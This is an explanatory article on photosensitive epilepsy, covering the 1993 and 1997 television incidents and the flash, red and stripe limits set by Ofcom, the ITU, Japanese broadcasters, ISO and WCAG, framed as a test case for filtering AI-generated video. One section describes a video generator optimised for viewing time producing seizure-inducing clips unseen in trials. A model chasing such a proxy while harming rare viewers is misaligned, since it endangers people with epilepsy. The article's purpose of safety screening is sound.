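# Seizure-inducing flashes and patterns as a test case for filtering AI-generated video

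## How screens cause seizures, and what a video generator optimises

In photosensitive epilepsy, flashing light or regular patterns, such as bold stripes, trigger seizures. A seizure is a spell of abnormal electrical activity in which large numbers of brain cells fire together. Light most often provokes tonic-clonic seizures, in which the person loses consciousness, stiffens and jerks. Other people only blank out for a few seconds or twitch. Sunlight flickering through a row of trees can set off a seizure, but television and video games are the most common triggers. Broadcasters and web standards bodies have responded by setting numerical limits on flashes and patterns, and software can check whether a video exceeds them. The condition is therefore a useful test case for the newer problem of keeping harmful material out of AI-generated video.

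### Who is at risk

About 1 person in 4,000 has photosensitive epilepsy, according to the figure used in *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy* (Jordan and Vanderheiden, 2024), a comparison of the five main sets of safety rules. This often-repeated figure is less certain than it seems. It comes from English studies of the 1990s, and Fisher, Acharya and colleagues (2022) warn in *Visually sensitive seizures*, a review for the US charity the Epilepsy Foundation, that selection bias may hide further cases. *Seizure triggered by flicker electroretinogram in a patient* cites a lower estimate of 1 in 10,000 overall, and 1 in 4,000 only between the ages of 5 and 24.

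The sources agree more on age. Photosensitivity is most common between 8 and 25, begins at 14 on average, and appears less and less often after 20. It is up to twice as common in females as in males. It runs in families, and identical twins nearly always share it. Most people do not seem to outgrow it. Jordan and Vanderheiden cite a follow-up in which 70% stayed photosensitive. However, Fisher and colleagues find the evidence on persistence hard to interpret, because a key study included many relatives of patients and counted mild signs that neurologists might now ignore.

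Neurologists diagnose photosensitivity with an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In the routine that *Seminar in Epileptology* describes, a technician places a strobe lamp in front of the patient's face in a dim room and runs bursts of flashes at one rate after another, with the patient's eyes open and then closed. In most people, the back of the brain responds with a rhythm at the same rate as the flashes or a multiple of it, which is normal. In a photosensitive person, the EEG shows spikes and slow waves instead, called the photoparoxysmal response. This response may stay near the back of the head or spread across the whole brain, and in some people it continues after the flashes stop. Technicians stop the flashes when they see a seizure building, so seizures during the test are rare. In a British survey that Fisher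 and colleagues cite, 0.7% of patients had a seizure during the flashes, and only two people had a tonic-clonic one.

People without epilepsy can show a photoparoxysmal response. Estimates of its prevalence in the general population range from 0.3% to 8%, at least twelve times the share with photosensitive epilepsy. One study found the response in 8.3% of 743 healthy children. The laboratory test can also miss people who have seizures. Of 35 people who had had a seizure while playing a video game, only 52% showed the response when tested. However, *The human photosensitive epilepsy model for clinical proof‐of‐principle trials* states that most patients with a clear history do show it if the laboratory follows the full procedure.

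Hardly anyone takes this test without a reason. Air forces are among the few bodies that routinely record EEGs from large numbers of healthy applicants. Other people tend to learn that they are photosensitive by having a seizure, and milder seizures can go unnoticed for years. The patient in the electroretinogram report had no known history of epilepsy and had a seizure during an eye examination that used flickering light. The same lack of awareness was apparent on a much larger scale in 1997, when a Pokémon broadcast sent 685 Japanese children to hospital.

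A warning, or a setting that the viewer has to switch on, helps only people who already know they are photosensitive. Protecting people who do not know means changing the video itself, because viewers cannot count on looking away in time. Jordan and Vanderheiden put visual reaction time at 160 milliseconds or more, by which point a video at 60 frames a second has already shown nine frames.

### From the screen to a seizure

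A seizure from a screen starts in the visual cortex, the region at the back of the brain that receives signals from the eyes. Each part of the visual field has its own patch of cortex, so a flash that fills more of the view excites more tissue. Epileptic activity begins when the excited tissue exceeds a critical area, which differs from person to person. Fisher and colleagues infer from experiments with patterns that the two halves of the brain reach that point independently. Moving back from a television reduces the risk because it shrinks the picture on the retina. The centre of the view matters more than the edges because the eye has more receptors there. Covering one eye with a hand also reduces the risk, but shutting both eyes generally does not, because bright light passes through the eyelids and spreads across the retina.

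Strong excitation causes a seizure only if the cells also fire in step. The best evidence is that stripes drifting smoothly in one direction do not provoke seizures, even though they cause discomfort and a large rise in blood flow in the visual cortex. This is presumably because the moving stripes reach different cells at different moments. The regularity of a repeating flash, or of evenly spaced stationary stripes, gives many cells the same timing. Television static changes constantly but at random, and Jordan and Vanderheiden know of no recorded response to it at ordinary viewing distances.

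Contrast determines how strongly the cells respond. *A Cerebral Basis for Visual Discomfort and Visual Stress*, a review from 2026, reports that the risk from stripes rises with their contrast and brightness, and linearly with the area of cortex they stimulate. Provocative patterns concentrate their detail where human vision is most sensitive, whereas natural scenes spread it over many sizes and directions. This may be why a printed fabric can trigger a seizure but a forest rarely does.

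Most people can watch the same flashes safely, so the brain must normally limit its response to them. Inhibitory cells quieten their neighbours, and the cortex reduces its response as the input grows stronger, which neuroscientists call gain control. In photosensitive people this damping appears to fail. Visual stimuli produce larger electrical responses in their brains than in those of healthy people, and weak magnetic pulses over the visual cortex more readily make them see spots of light. Hanif and Musick (2021), in *Reflex Epilepsy*, discuss a possible cause, a shortage of inhibition by GABA, the chemical that most inhibitory cells release. Fisher and colleagues call the mechanisms "largely unknown". Chance also plays a part, because the same pattern does not provoke a response in the same person every time.

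Epileptic activity can spread forwards from the visual cortex through the parietal lobe to the frontal lobe. In one group of patients, the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, was involved only when the photoparoxysmal response led to a tonic-clonic seizure. Hanif and Musick report that among people with both seizures and a photoparoxysmal response, 42% have seizures only when light provokes them, 40% have both light-provoked and spontaneous seizures, and 18% have only spontaneous ones.

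Deep red is a special case because it can provoke a response even when brightness barely changes. The eye's three kinds of colour receptor, or cones, respond to long, medium and short wavelengths. Most colours excite more than one kind, and the signals partly inhibit one another. Deep red light excites only the long-wavelength cones, so that inhibition is missing. This account is probably incomplete. Jordan and Vanderheiden describe a reanalysis by Haigh, Cooper and Wilkins of older data on coloured flicker, in which the distance between the two alternating colours on a standard colour chart accounted for 75% of the variation in responses. The size of the colour change may therefore matter as much as the redness. Nobody has yet run the experiments needed to separate the two properly.

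### Response by flash rate

The evidence on flash rate is more direct. In this field, a flash is a pair of opposing changes, such as from dark to bright and back. Graham Harding and Peter Jeavons, two British specialists in photosensitive epilepsy, tested 170 patients at a range of flash rates and found that 3% showed a photoparoxysmal response at 3 flashes a second. Jordan and Vanderheiden replotted the results and give 11% at 5 flashes a second, a peak of nearly 90% in the mid-teens, 49% at 50 and 4% at 65. Each percentage is the share of patients whose sensitive range includes that rate. Some patients have a narrow range, while others, particularly those who take no medication, respond to any rate between 2 and 60 flashes a second.

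Most of the guidelines allow no more than three flashes in any second. The curve supports this limit, since raising it from three to five would more than triple the share of patients who respond. A much stricter limit would gain little, because 2% still respond at one and a half flashes a second, and it would forbid a good deal of ordinary editing. Few patients respond at 65 flashes a second or more, but this is of almost no practical use. One flash needs at least two frames, so the video would have to run at 130 frames a second or more, and film and television run at between 24 and 60.

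The share of patients who would have a seizure in front of a screen flashing three times a second should be lower than 3%, because Harding and Jeavons counted EEG responses rather than seizures, and clinical lamps are far brighter than screens. The lamps' luminance (the light that a surface emits towards the viewer, in candelas per square metre) runs from 400 to 10,000 or more, while the guidelines mostly assume a screen of 200.

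In contrast, *IPS Interest in the EEG of Patients after a Single Epileptic Seizure* reports that 38% of photosensitive patients (five of 13) responded at only 2 flashes a second. The laboratory had them breathe fast and deeply during the flashes, which can itself bring on some kinds of seizure, and the paper gives this as a likely reason for the difference. A sample of 13 is too small to overturn the result from 170 patients, but it suggests that the curve shifts with a person's state, which fits the reports that tiredness and lack of sleep make a seizure more likely.

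### The gamma-oscillation hypothesis

A still picture of stripes can cause seizures in some people, which flash rate cannot explain. In 2017 Dora Hermes and colleagues proposed that the images that trigger seizures in photosensitive people are the same ones that evoke strong gamma oscillations in healthy brains. Gamma oscillations are rhythmic electrical activity, at roughly 30 to 80 cycles a second, that appears in the visual cortex when people look at certain images.

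Medical Xpress' *Why some images trigger seizures* (2017) summarises the team's evidence, a review of earlier experiments. High-contrast stripes evoke strong gamma oscillations and are also the still images most likely to set off epileptic activity. Random visual noise does neither. Lowering the contrast or crossing the stripes into a plaid-like pattern weakens the oscillations. Hermes suggested that building designers might avoid the patterns that evoke the strongest oscillations. Winawer added that the link to seizures is specific to gamma oscillations and does not hold for brain activity in general, such as the overall rate at which cells fire.

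Hermes, Petridou and colleagues (2019), in *An image-computable model for the stimulus selectivity of gamma oscillations*, collected data on that distinction by showing 86 images to three people who had electrodes on the surface of the visual cortex. They separated the recorded signal into a gamma component and a broadband component that tracks general activity. Most of the images raised the broadband signal, but only the striped gratings raised gamma by much. When a pattern combined more orientations, broadband activity rose and gamma fell. Strong gamma responses were therefore limited to a narrow class of images, which looks like the risky class. But three people is a very small group, and the study compared brain signals without testing which images provoke seizures in patients.

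Studies of photosensitive patients give more direct evidence. Fisher and colleagues cite several in which visual stimuli evoked stronger gamma activity in patients than in other people. In another study, with 10 patients and 8 controls, gamma activity was unusually synchronised in the patients just before a photoparoxysmal response. *The gamma response to colour hue in humans* extends the parallel to colour, since the hues that evoke the most gamma activity seem to match those that provoke responses in patients. However, the patients reacted most to colours that alternated much faster than any in that experiment.

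All of this evidence is correlational, and it fits two opposite accounts. The oscillations could be a step on the way to a seizure. Or, as *Do cortical gamma oscillations promote or suppress perception?* points out, they could be a protective response to provocative images that keeps normal activity from becoming epileptic. Gamma partly reflects the activity of inhibitory cells, and Hermes and colleagues themselves interpret it as a marker of gain control, which seems to fit the second account better.

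*Sensory sensitivity and visual discomfort are not associated with altered gamma oscillations* (Sumner, Powell and colleagues, 2026) compared gamma activity with visual discomfort in 166 healthy volunteers and found no correlation. It also found no difference in gamma activity between a group who disliked stripes and a group who didn't mind them. This counts against the idea that unusual gamma activity explains why some people find stripes unpleasant. The study does not directly test the 2017 proposal, which compares images rather than people, and its volunteers were not epilepsy patients.

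The limits on flashing do not depend on whether this hypothesis is correct, because they are based on photoparoxysmal responses that researchers observed, whatever the cause. The hypothesis is of practical interest because laboratories can measure gamma activity without provoking a seizure, and a computer can adjust a picture to raise or lower the gamma activity that a model predicts from it.

### Generators, scores and filters

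A video generator is a model that produces moving images from text, other images or a user's actions. Developers train it on a large collection of video, adjusting its internal numbers until its output resembles the collection. If the collection includes strobe lights and rapid cuts, the generator can produce them too, even when nobody asks for them.

Optimisation means repeatedly changing a model, or its output, to raise a score. A company might generate several versions of a clip, keep the one that people watch longest, train the generator to make clips more like it, and repeat. Viewing time is then a proxy, a measurable substitute for what the company really wants, which may be to benefit viewers. A proxy can keep rising while the real aim suffers, and this is easy to miss when the harm is rare. If 1 person in 4,000 has photosensitive epilepsy, a trial with 1,000 randomly chosen viewers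 has about a 78% chance of including nobody who has it. A clip that would give such a person a seizure could therefore win the trial without any sign of harm in the results.

A constraint is a condition that every output must meet, however well it scores. Developers can enforce one with an output filter, which is software between the generator and the viewer. A screening tool is an output filter that measures a video against the limits and passes or fails it. A miss is a hazardous video that the tool passes. A playback filter lets every video through but alters the picture as it plays to weaken the flashes.

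## The 1993 advertisement and the 1997 Pokémon broadcast

An advertisement for instant noodles led to the first television rules on flashing images. In February 1993, British television began showing a 40-second advertisement for Golden Wonder's Pot Noodle, in which a newsreader spoke in front of flashing computer graphics. The Independent Television Commission (ITC), which regulated commercial television at the time, received 29 complaints. It suspended the advertisement only after learning that three viewers had had seizures, and by then the three-week run was over. The director had anticipated the problem and told a magazine beforehand that the makers "did not use a dangerous frequency", but they had no published limit to check this against.

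Accounts of the harm differ. Jordan and Vanderheiden report at least three seizures, and Harding and Harding (2007), in *Photosensitive Epilepsy and Image Safety*, report three. Fisher and colleagues add that one person died. Graham Harding, who advised the ITC on the case, does not mention a death. In Fisher and colleagues' review, the sentence before this claim is about a boy who died in 1992 while playing a video game, so the two cases may have become mixed up.

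Harding, one of the two specialists behind the flash-rate curve, then drew up guidelines for the ITC that restricted flashes and repetitive patterns. Some broadcasts broke the guidelines, so the ITC wrote them into its code for broadcasters. Japan still had no such rules in 1997.

### The broadcast of 16 December 1997

The Pokémon cartoon was one of the most popular children's programmes in Japan when the network TV Tokyo showed its 38th episode, in which the characters go inside a computer. The most detailed account is *Pokémon Story* (Hatakeyama and Kubo, 2000). Kubo was one of Pokémon's producers and so hardly neutral, but the book draws on a 165-page report that TV Tokyo compiled within a year of the broadcast.

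The network's investigators counted 25 passages in the episode, each lasting a second or more, with flashes, strobe effects or sudden cuts, compared with an average of 7.6 in the first 37 episodes. Japanese animators routinely alternated background colours quickly to make a scene stand out, a technique they called *paka-paka*, but this was the first episode of the series in which the entire background flickered between red and blue. The flicker appeared when Pikachu, the show's best-known creature, used electricity against a missile. Calls to the emergency number began immediately afterwards. According to Tes' *Return of the Pocket Monsters* (1998), the producers had thought the scenes contained only normal computer graphics.

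The number of children who went to hospital is usually given as 685. Neon Vagabond's *Dennō Senshi Porygon*, a wiki article, attributes this figure to Japan's Fire Defence Agency, which counted 310 boys and 375 girls taken to hospital by ambulance. *Photo-Dependent Reflex Seizures* (Strzelecka, Mazurkiewicz and colleagues, 2022) gives 687, and TV Tokyo knew of about 750. TV Tokyo's report has only 135 children staying overnight, so Harding and Harding probably overstate when they write that hospitals admitted all 685.

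Doctors established that 560 of the 685 had had definite seizures. For 76% of the 560, or about 425 people, it was their first. A British survey that Harding and Harding cited found 5.7 new cases of photosensitive epilepsy a year per 100,000 people aged 7 to 19. TV Tokyo estimated that 3.45 million children aged 4 to 12 were watching. At the British rate, a group of that size would produce about 200 new cases a year, so the broadcast caused roughly two years' worth in one evening. The comparison is only rough because the ages and countries differ.

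An official report also concluded that over 10% of all viewers had symptoms, including headache and dizziness. This figure covers more than seizures. A tenth of 3.45 million is 345,000, which is about 500 times the number of children taken away by ambulance and far more than could have photosensitive epilepsy on any estimate. Flashing images can cause dizziness and eye pain without causing a seizure. Some people may also have remembered or imagined a headache after days of alarming news.

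AnimeNation's *Pokemon Induced Epilepsy Debunked* summarises a more sceptical article in the *Southern Medical Journal*, which attributed most of the 13,000 cases reported within two days to mass hysteria but accepted that a small fraction of the children had real photosensitive reactions. Mass hysteria is a plausible explanation for the later cases but not for most of the early ones. According to AnimeNation, 618 children were already on their way to hospital half an hour after the programme ended. The first news report did not go out until eight o'clock, more than an hour after the missile scene. There is also some EEG evidence of photosensitivity. *Photosensitive fits elicited by TV animation* (1998) describes 20 patients aged 6 to 30, of whom 13 had had a convulsion and the other seven mainly nausea or vomiting. Twelve of the 20 showed a photoparoxysmal response, compared with at most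 8% of the general population.

Jordan and Vanderheiden add that more people sought medical help after news programmes repeated the clip that evening. Hatakeyama and Kubo write that TV Tokyo refused to give other broadcasters the footage. Both statements can be true if those broadcasters had made their own recordings.

Published descriptions of the Pokémon sequence also differ. Harding and Harding describe four seconds of red frames alternating with cyan, a greenish blue. Hayashi, Miura and colleagues (2018), in *Case of convulsive seizure developing during electroretinographic recordings*, give the same length and colours and a rate of 12 flashes a second, citing a 1999 paper by Takada and colleagues on the seizures. Jordan and Vanderheiden give the same rate but call the colours red and blue. Gasparini, Dainelli and colleagues (2025), in *Red‐light flashing pens and seizures in children*,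 also describe red and blue but give a length of six seconds.

Four seconds seems the safer figure, since it comes from Takada's paper and from Harding, whom TV Tokyo's researchers asked to help analyse the episode. The figures may differ because the episode contained more than one such passage. According to TV Tokyo's report, the red-and-blue flicker appeared in several parts of the programme between 6:46 and 6:52 p.m. The exact length doesn't matter for setting limits, because 12 flashes a second is four times the rate that most guidelines now allow.

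### An earlier warning

A smaller incident of the same kind had already occurred in March 1997, when four children fell ill while watching a cartoon on NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, and one was hospitalised. NHK did not investigate the cause. It disclosed the case the day after the Pokémon broadcast, and a day later it apologised and said that an investigation in March might have prevented the Pokémon incident.

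The press treated the problem as specific to Pokémon until NHK's admission led journalists to realise that cartoons on every network used the same techniques. Within three days of the broadcast, the health ministry had set up a research team, and NHK and the commercial broadcasters had agreed to write joint guidelines. TV Tokyo took the series off the air and sent researchers to Britain to study the ITC's rules.

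### Why red became part of the rules

The red and blue states differed in luminance by only about 25 cd/m², about an eighth of the range that the guidelines assume for a screen. Most of the guidelines now treat a change of 20 cd/m² as potentially hazardous, so a rule about luminance alone could have caught this sequence but would have missed one with a slightly smaller difference. Investigators suspected that the colours made the sequence more dangerous than the change in luminance alone would have.

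Salon (1999) describes a direct test of this idea. Tobimatsu and colleagues recorded the EEGs of four boys whom the episode had affected while they watched it again, first in black and white and then in colour. Two of the boys reacted to the black-and-white version, so changes in brightness were enough for them, and all four reacted to the colour version. After further tests, Tobimatsu concluded that the rapid changes between blue and red had mattered most. However, the test included only four boys, and all of them saw the colour version second, so the earlier exposure could have contributed to the result.

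Other evidence suggests that brightness and colour act separately. Fisher and colleagues describe work by Takahashi, who distinguished a response to deep red light from a response to bright flashes of any colour. Filters that dealt with only one of these prevented a photoparoxysmal response in about half of cases, compared with 90% for filters that dealt with both.

Takahashi and Tsukahara had already reported in 1980 that deep red light was more provocative than other light, even when it was dim. But Harding and Jeavons had found no significant difference between colours at equal luminance. This mixed evidence may be why red did not feature prominently in rules before the Pokémon broadcast.

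In a further study, researchers measured the television sets in the homes of 13 photosensitive children, some of whom had had a seizure during the episode. The sets of the children who had seizures gave out more deep red light, at wavelengths between 720 and 780 nanometres, than the sets of those who had not reacted. The researchers suspected that the extra light came from a metal part inside the picture tube that grew hot and glowed. It increased as the set warmed up and was present whatever colour the screen was showing.

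This could help to explain why one photosensitive child had a seizure and another did not, but it is weak evidence because the sets may also have differed in size, brightness or distance from the child. The human eye responds poorly to light at such long wavelengths, and the glow was steady rather than flashing, so the researchers could only suggest that it made viewers more likely to react to the red flashes in the cartoon. If they were right, part of the hazard ended when picture tubes went out of use. The red in current wide-colour television standards has a wavelength of 630 nanometres, well below that range.

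In April 1998, before there was a settled explanation, Japan's public broadcaster NHK and 民放連, the association of commercial stations, issued joint guidelines on visual techniques, *アニメーション等の映像手法について* (1998). The guidelines call for great care with flashing, especially in "vivid red", and with high-contrast reversals, rapid scene changes and regular patterns. They also note that television inherently flickers, so the risk can be greatly reduced but not eliminated. Pokémon returned to the air the same month. Current international guidance goes further on colour. *Guidance for the reduction of photosensitive epileptic seizures caused by television* (2019), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, describes a change to or from saturated red as potentially harmful whatever its luminance.

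### Whether the rules worked

Some evidence suggests that the broadcast guidelines reduced seizures. Fisher and colleagues cite a Japanese study suggesting that fewer people had a first seizure while watching television because of the guidelines. Jordan and Vanderheiden credit enforcement in Japan and the UK with "some success" in reducing complaints and cases. Gasparini and colleagues say only that the rules were associated with fewer television seizures in Japan. This more cautious wording seems right because no country had a comparison group that kept watching unregulated television.

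That caution matters because screens also changed over the same years. Old picture tubes flickered regardless of what they showed, at 50 times a second in Europe, and the screens that replaced them mostly do not. In one study that Fisher and colleagues cite, 59% of people with a history of light-induced seizures showed epileptic activity in front of a 50-hertz television, compared with 29% in front of a 100-hertz one. Better screens would therefore have reduced seizures even without rules. This objection is stronger for the UK than for Japan, where sets refreshed 60 times a second. Harding and Harding report that only 15% of photosensitive patients are sensitive to that rate, compared with 49% at 50 hertz.

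In Japan, the Pokémon broadcast triggered about 425 first seizures in one evening. Some of those children would otherwise have had their first seizure during a later programme, so the number of first seizures might have fallen afterwards whatever broadcasters did. "Enforcement" is also a strong word for the Japanese system, since under the 1998 guidelines each station draws up its own internal rules voluntarily.

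Counting major incidents does not settle the question either. Japan has had no incident comparable to the 1997 broadcast, before or since, and the UK's worst recorded incident happened after the rules were introduced.

### The London 2012 film and Ofcom's record

In 2007, television showed a promotional film for the London 2012 Olympics in which a diver entered a pool and the water turned into multi-coloured flashes for more than two seconds. Thirty people complained of seizures. The film clearly broke the guidelines, and broadcasters already had software that could detect this. According to a trade article by Mark Hodgetts, which misdates the event to 2008, nobody had checked the film before it aired in an early-morning news programme. When someone later ran it through Harding's analyser, it failed.

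The film is better evidence for the content of the rules than for their enforcement, because the measurements correctly identified the hazardous material but were made only after the broadcast.

Jordan and Vanderheiden also reviewed the decisions that Ofcom, the ITC's successor, published in its bulletins from 2005 to 2021. They found 30 broadcasts that exceeded the guidelines, just under two a year. Viewers made 80% of the complaints that started these cases. The low total is encouraging, but it includes only breaches that came to Ofcom's attention. It would not include a hazardous clip that nobody complained about, and someone who has a first seizure while watching television may not connect it to the broadcast.

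Epilepsy Action's *Creating accessible visual content for people with epilepsy* quotes Ofcom's requirement that broadcasters "maintain a low level of risk" to photosensitive viewers. Ofcom's rules also allow a broadcaster with a good editorial reason to show flashing images that exceed the guidance if it gives a spoken warning first.

### Flashing pens

Broadcast rules do not apply to objects. Gasparini and colleagues describe two unrelated 9-year-old girls who had seizures while looking at the same type of children's novelty pen, which had a flashing red light. Both stared without moving or responding for several minutes. The pen flashed about 15 times a second, five times the usual limit for television.

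The evidence is stronger for the first girl, because doctors showed her the pen during an EEG and epileptic activity appeared three seconds after she began looking at it. They did not repeat this test with the second girl, although she too had a photoparoxysmal response to a strobe lamp. Both did well on medication. Two cases are too few to show how often such pens cause seizures, and a limit written for screens would be hard to apply to pens, since a pen fills much of the view only when a child holds it close.

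The pens come with a leaflet that mentions seizures, but Gasparini and colleagues describe such warnings as vague and hard to find. A clearer warning might have helped the first girl, who had already had a seizure on a fairground ride with strobe lights, but the second girl had never had one before.

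## The numerical limits in broadcast and web standards

Five main sets of rules limit flashing on screens. The oldest is the guidance that Graham Harding drew up after the 1993 advertisement. The ITC first issued it in November 1994, and Ofcom still uses it with few changes. The ITU's recommendation BT.1702 closely matches the wording of a revised edition, the ITC's *Guidance Note for Licensees on Flashing Images and Regular Patterns in Television* (2001). The Japanese broadcasters have had their own rules since 1998. ISO 9241-391, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers images on any electronic display. For the web, criterion 2.3.1 of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C)'s Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) covers flashing.

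The close agreement between these rules is weaker support for the numbers than it seems, because Harding worked on several of them and they rest largely on the same body of research. He helped to produce the flash-rate curve, drew up the ITC's guidance and, with Cambridge Research Systems, a company that sells software for checking video, advised on the W3C's limits. He was also the first author of *Photic- and Pattern-induced Seizures* (Harding, Wilkins and colleagues, 2005), an American expert consensus with nearly the same limits, in which he disclosed a financial relationship with the company.

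The ITU still lists its November 2023 version as in force. Ofcom's limits are in an annex to its *Section 2 Guidance Notes* (2017), and a leaflet from the charity Epilepsy Society (2025) gives the same maximum of three flashes a second. Jordan and Vanderheiden list the latest dates for the other three sets of limits as 2020 (Japan), 2021 (ISO, with no substantive change) and 2023 (WCAG). The newest expert advice is *Visually-provoked seizures* by Fisher, Wilkins and colleagues (2026), which follows up the American consensus of 2005. It is addressed to patients, doctors, designers and regulators, and it does not replace any of the five sets.

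The table shows the point at which flashing counts as potentially hazardous under each set of rules. The luminance limits are for standard video and are based on an assumed peak white of 200 cd/m².

| Rules | Flashes per second | Luminance change | Red | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | More than 3, unless at least 9 frames apart | 20 cd/m² or more, if the darker state is below 160 | Any change to or from saturated red | More than 25% of the screen |
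| ITU-R BT.1702 | More than 3, unless at least 334 or 360 milliseconds apart | Same as Ofcom | Same as Ofcom | More than 25% of the screen |
| Japanese broadcasters | More than 5 for moderate changes, 3 for larger ones, 1.5 for changes across most of the screen | 10–20% of brightness (moderate) or more than 20% (larger) | "Particular care" with pure red | More than 25% of the screen |
| ISO 9241-391 | More than 3, but more than 65 is acceptable | Same as Ofcom | Saturated red, with a minimum colour difference | More than 25% of the screen |
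| WCAG 2.3.1 | More than 3 | 0.1 or more of peak luminance, if the darker state is below 0.8 | Same as ISO since 2023 | More than 25% of any 10° field of view |

### Rate, magnitude and area together

A sequence breaks the rules only if it flashes too many times in a second, each flash involves a large enough change in luminance or a change to or from saturated red, and the flashing covers enough of the screen. A single burst from a photographer's flashgun passes because it does not repeat. A small blinking cursor passes because of its size, however fast it blinks. In their 2022 review, Fisher and colleagues similarly explain that the flashing lights on police cars rarely cause seizures because they seldom fill much of the view.

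A flash consists of two transitions, so three flashes make six, and a seventh transition within the same second breaks the limit. Ofcom and the ITU add that successive flashes are acceptable if they begin at least 360 milliseconds apart on 50-hertz television, or 334 on 60-hertz television. A sequence with all its flashes that far apart already meets the limit of three flashes a second, because three gaps of 334 milliseconds last 1,002 milliseconds, so the fourth flash begins more than a second after the first. At 25 frames a second, 360 milliseconds is nine frames. Eight would be too few, because three gaps of eight frames last only 960 milliseconds.

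Jordan and Vanderheiden interpret the clause more loosely, so that one long gap restarts the count. Two quick flashes, a half-second pause and two more quick flashes would then pass under Ofcom's and the ITU's rules but fail under the others. They recommend leaving the clause out because the experiments behind the limits used evenly spaced flashes and did not test whether a pause makes the sequence safe.

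The Japanese rules are looser for moderate changes in brightness, allowing stations to show up to five flashes a second for two seconds. They are stricter when a larger change covers at least 80% of the screen, as in a cut between a dark scene and a bright one, and then allow only three transitions a second, or one and a half flashes. Harding and Jeavons's curve rises steeply between three and five flashes a second, but the looser limit should add less risk than the curve implies because it applies only to moderate changes.

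Only the ISO standard has an upper limit on flash rate, above which it allows flashing again because few people respond to flashes that fast. As worded, the limit counts the total flashes in a second, so it could wrongly exempt a second that mixes slower and faster flashing. Jordan and Vanderheiden propose testing the gap between flashes instead.

### How the rules measure a change in luminance

For standard video, Ofcom, the ITU and ISO count a transition if

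L(high) − L(low) ≥ 20 cd/m², where L(low) < 160 cd/m².

Here L(high) and L(low) are the luminances of the brighter and darker states. WCAG uses relative luminance, a scale from 0 for black to 1 for the brightest white. Under WCAG, a change counts if it is at least 0.1 and the darker state is below 0.8. On a screen with a peak of 200 cd/m², the WCAG and broadcast tests are identical.

The cut-off at 160 hardly matters for standard video, in which only 40 cd/m² remain between that level and peak white. High dynamic range (HDR) video can be much brighter. The ITU assumes a peak white of 1,000 or 10,000 cd/m², depending on the format. A step of 20 cd/m² is obvious in a dark picture but faint in one that is already very bright, so above 160 the ITU switches to a relative measure called Michelson contrast:

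(L(high) − L(low)) / (L(high) + L(low)) > 1/17.

The fraction 1/17 makes the two tests give the same limit when the darker state is 160 cd/m². If the brighter state is 180, the difference is 20, the sum is 340, and 20/340 is 1/17. The 1/17 test allows an increase of up to one eighth, so a picture at 400 cd/m² would have to brighten to more than 450 before the change counted.

Software also has to convert the numbers in a video file into luminance, because the two are not proportional. In the ITU's conversion table, a signal at 20% of its range produces only about 4 cd/m², and a signal at 38% produces 20. The Japanese rules specify a percentage of brightness without fully explaining the unit. According to an article by Hodgetts that Jordan and Vanderheiden cite, the analysis uses the unconverted signal. If so, a change from black to just over 4 cd/m² counts as large in Japan, although it is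 about a fifth of the limit elsewhere. A change from 123 to 200 cd/m² is almost four times the limit elsewhere, but would count as moderate in Japan because it covers only 18% of the signal range. A video could therefore pass in Japan and fail in Britain, or the other way round.

The figure of 20 cd/m² has less direct support than the limit on flash rate. It comes from experiments in which researchers varied the luminance of the light and dark stripes in a pattern. They could not derive it from the flash tests that neurologists use for diagnosis, because the lamps in those tests are much brighter than a television.

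### How the rules measure red

ISO and WCAG call a colour saturated red if

R / (R + G + B) ≥ 0.8,

where R, G and B are the amounts of red, green and blue light on a linear scale from 0 to 1. The ITU and Ofcom do not define the term, and the ITU acknowledges that software will probably need a more explicit definition.

The formula includes colours that many people would not call red. Jordan and Vanderheiden's examples include a reddish orange, a pink and a nearly black shade. They could not find out where the formula came from, but Cambridge Research Systems has described it as its own definition, adopted "in the absence of a specific definition". The formula is probably stricter than necessary for very dark shades, which give off little light.

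A red transition also needs a large enough difference between the two colours. ISO and the current WCAG measure this on a chromaticity diagram from 1976, a chart that shows colours without regard to their brightness and spaces them roughly according to how different they look. Each colour has two coordinates, u′ and v′, and the distance between the two colours must be greater than 0.2:

√((u′₁ − u′₂)² + (v′₁ − v′₂)²) > 0.2.

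Pure red is at (0.451, 0.523) and the reddish orange at (0.309, 0.540), so they are about 0.14 apart. Alternating them does not count as a red flash, even though both are saturated reds. On a standard screen it would still count as an ordinary luminance flash, since the orange is about 35 cd/m² brighter.

Until 2023, WCAG's test calculated (R − G − B) × 320 for each colour, replaced negative results with zero, and counted a transition if the two results differed by more than 20. That test was stricter about similar colours and counted a change between pure red and a slightly paler red. The W3C changed it after Jordan and Vanderheiden suggested adopting ISO's version, so the two researchers are not neutral judges of the change. They argue that colours 0.2 apart are more visibly distinct. Most experiments have alternated colours of very different hues, and there is little evidence on where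 the limit should be.

### Stripes

Bold patterns have separate limits because they can provoke seizures without flashing. The ITC treated a pattern as potentially harmful if it had more than five pairs of clearly visible light and dark stripes that differed in luminance by as much as a hazardous flash does. Stationary stripes could cover at most 40% of the screen, and stripes that flashed, oscillated, changed direction or reversed contrast could cover at most 25%. The limits applied equally to curved stripes and to rows of repeated shapes such as polka dots, but patterns that flowed smoothly in one direction were exempt. The ITU repeats these limits as additional guidance that some countries use. WCAG 2.3.1 has no limit on patterns.

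In 2005, Arnold Wilkins, John Emmett and Harding proposed a simpler and more protective scheme, which Harding and colleagues included in the American consensus. It applies if a pattern covers more than 25% of a television screen at a normal viewing distance, its lightest stripe is brighter than 50 cd/m², and it stays on the screen for at least half a second. Such a pattern may have up to five pairs of stripes if they oscillate, flash, change direction or reverse contrast, and up to eight if they are still or drift smoothly. The minimum is half a second because, in Wilkins's and Harding's experience, shorter exposures very rarely provoke epileptic activity. Jordan and Vanderheiden's summary of the 2005 proposal mentions the larger allowance only for drifting stripes.

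Each scheme is stricter than the other in some cases. Seven pairs of stationary stripes across half the screen would break the ITC's limit but meet the consensus, and ten pairs across 30% of the screen would do the reverse. The two also differ on drifting stripes, which the ITC exempted and the consensus limits to eight pairs. The exemption fits the laboratory evidence that smooth drift does not make brain cells fire in step. However, Harding and colleagues write that experience suggests drifting patterns are about as risky as stationary ones on television. One possible reason is that viewers' eyes follow the stripes, which would hold the pattern still on the retina.

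Counting stripes is easy, but it ignores their width. In their 2026 consensus, Fisher and colleagues advise designers to avoid still or oscillating stripes with about one to eight pairs per degree of the visual field. Six pairs across a monitor that fills 31 degrees work out to about 0.2 pairs per degree. These stripes are much broader than the ones designers are advised to avoid, but they exceed the ITC's limit of five pairs, so a count alone will probably flag some harmless patterns.

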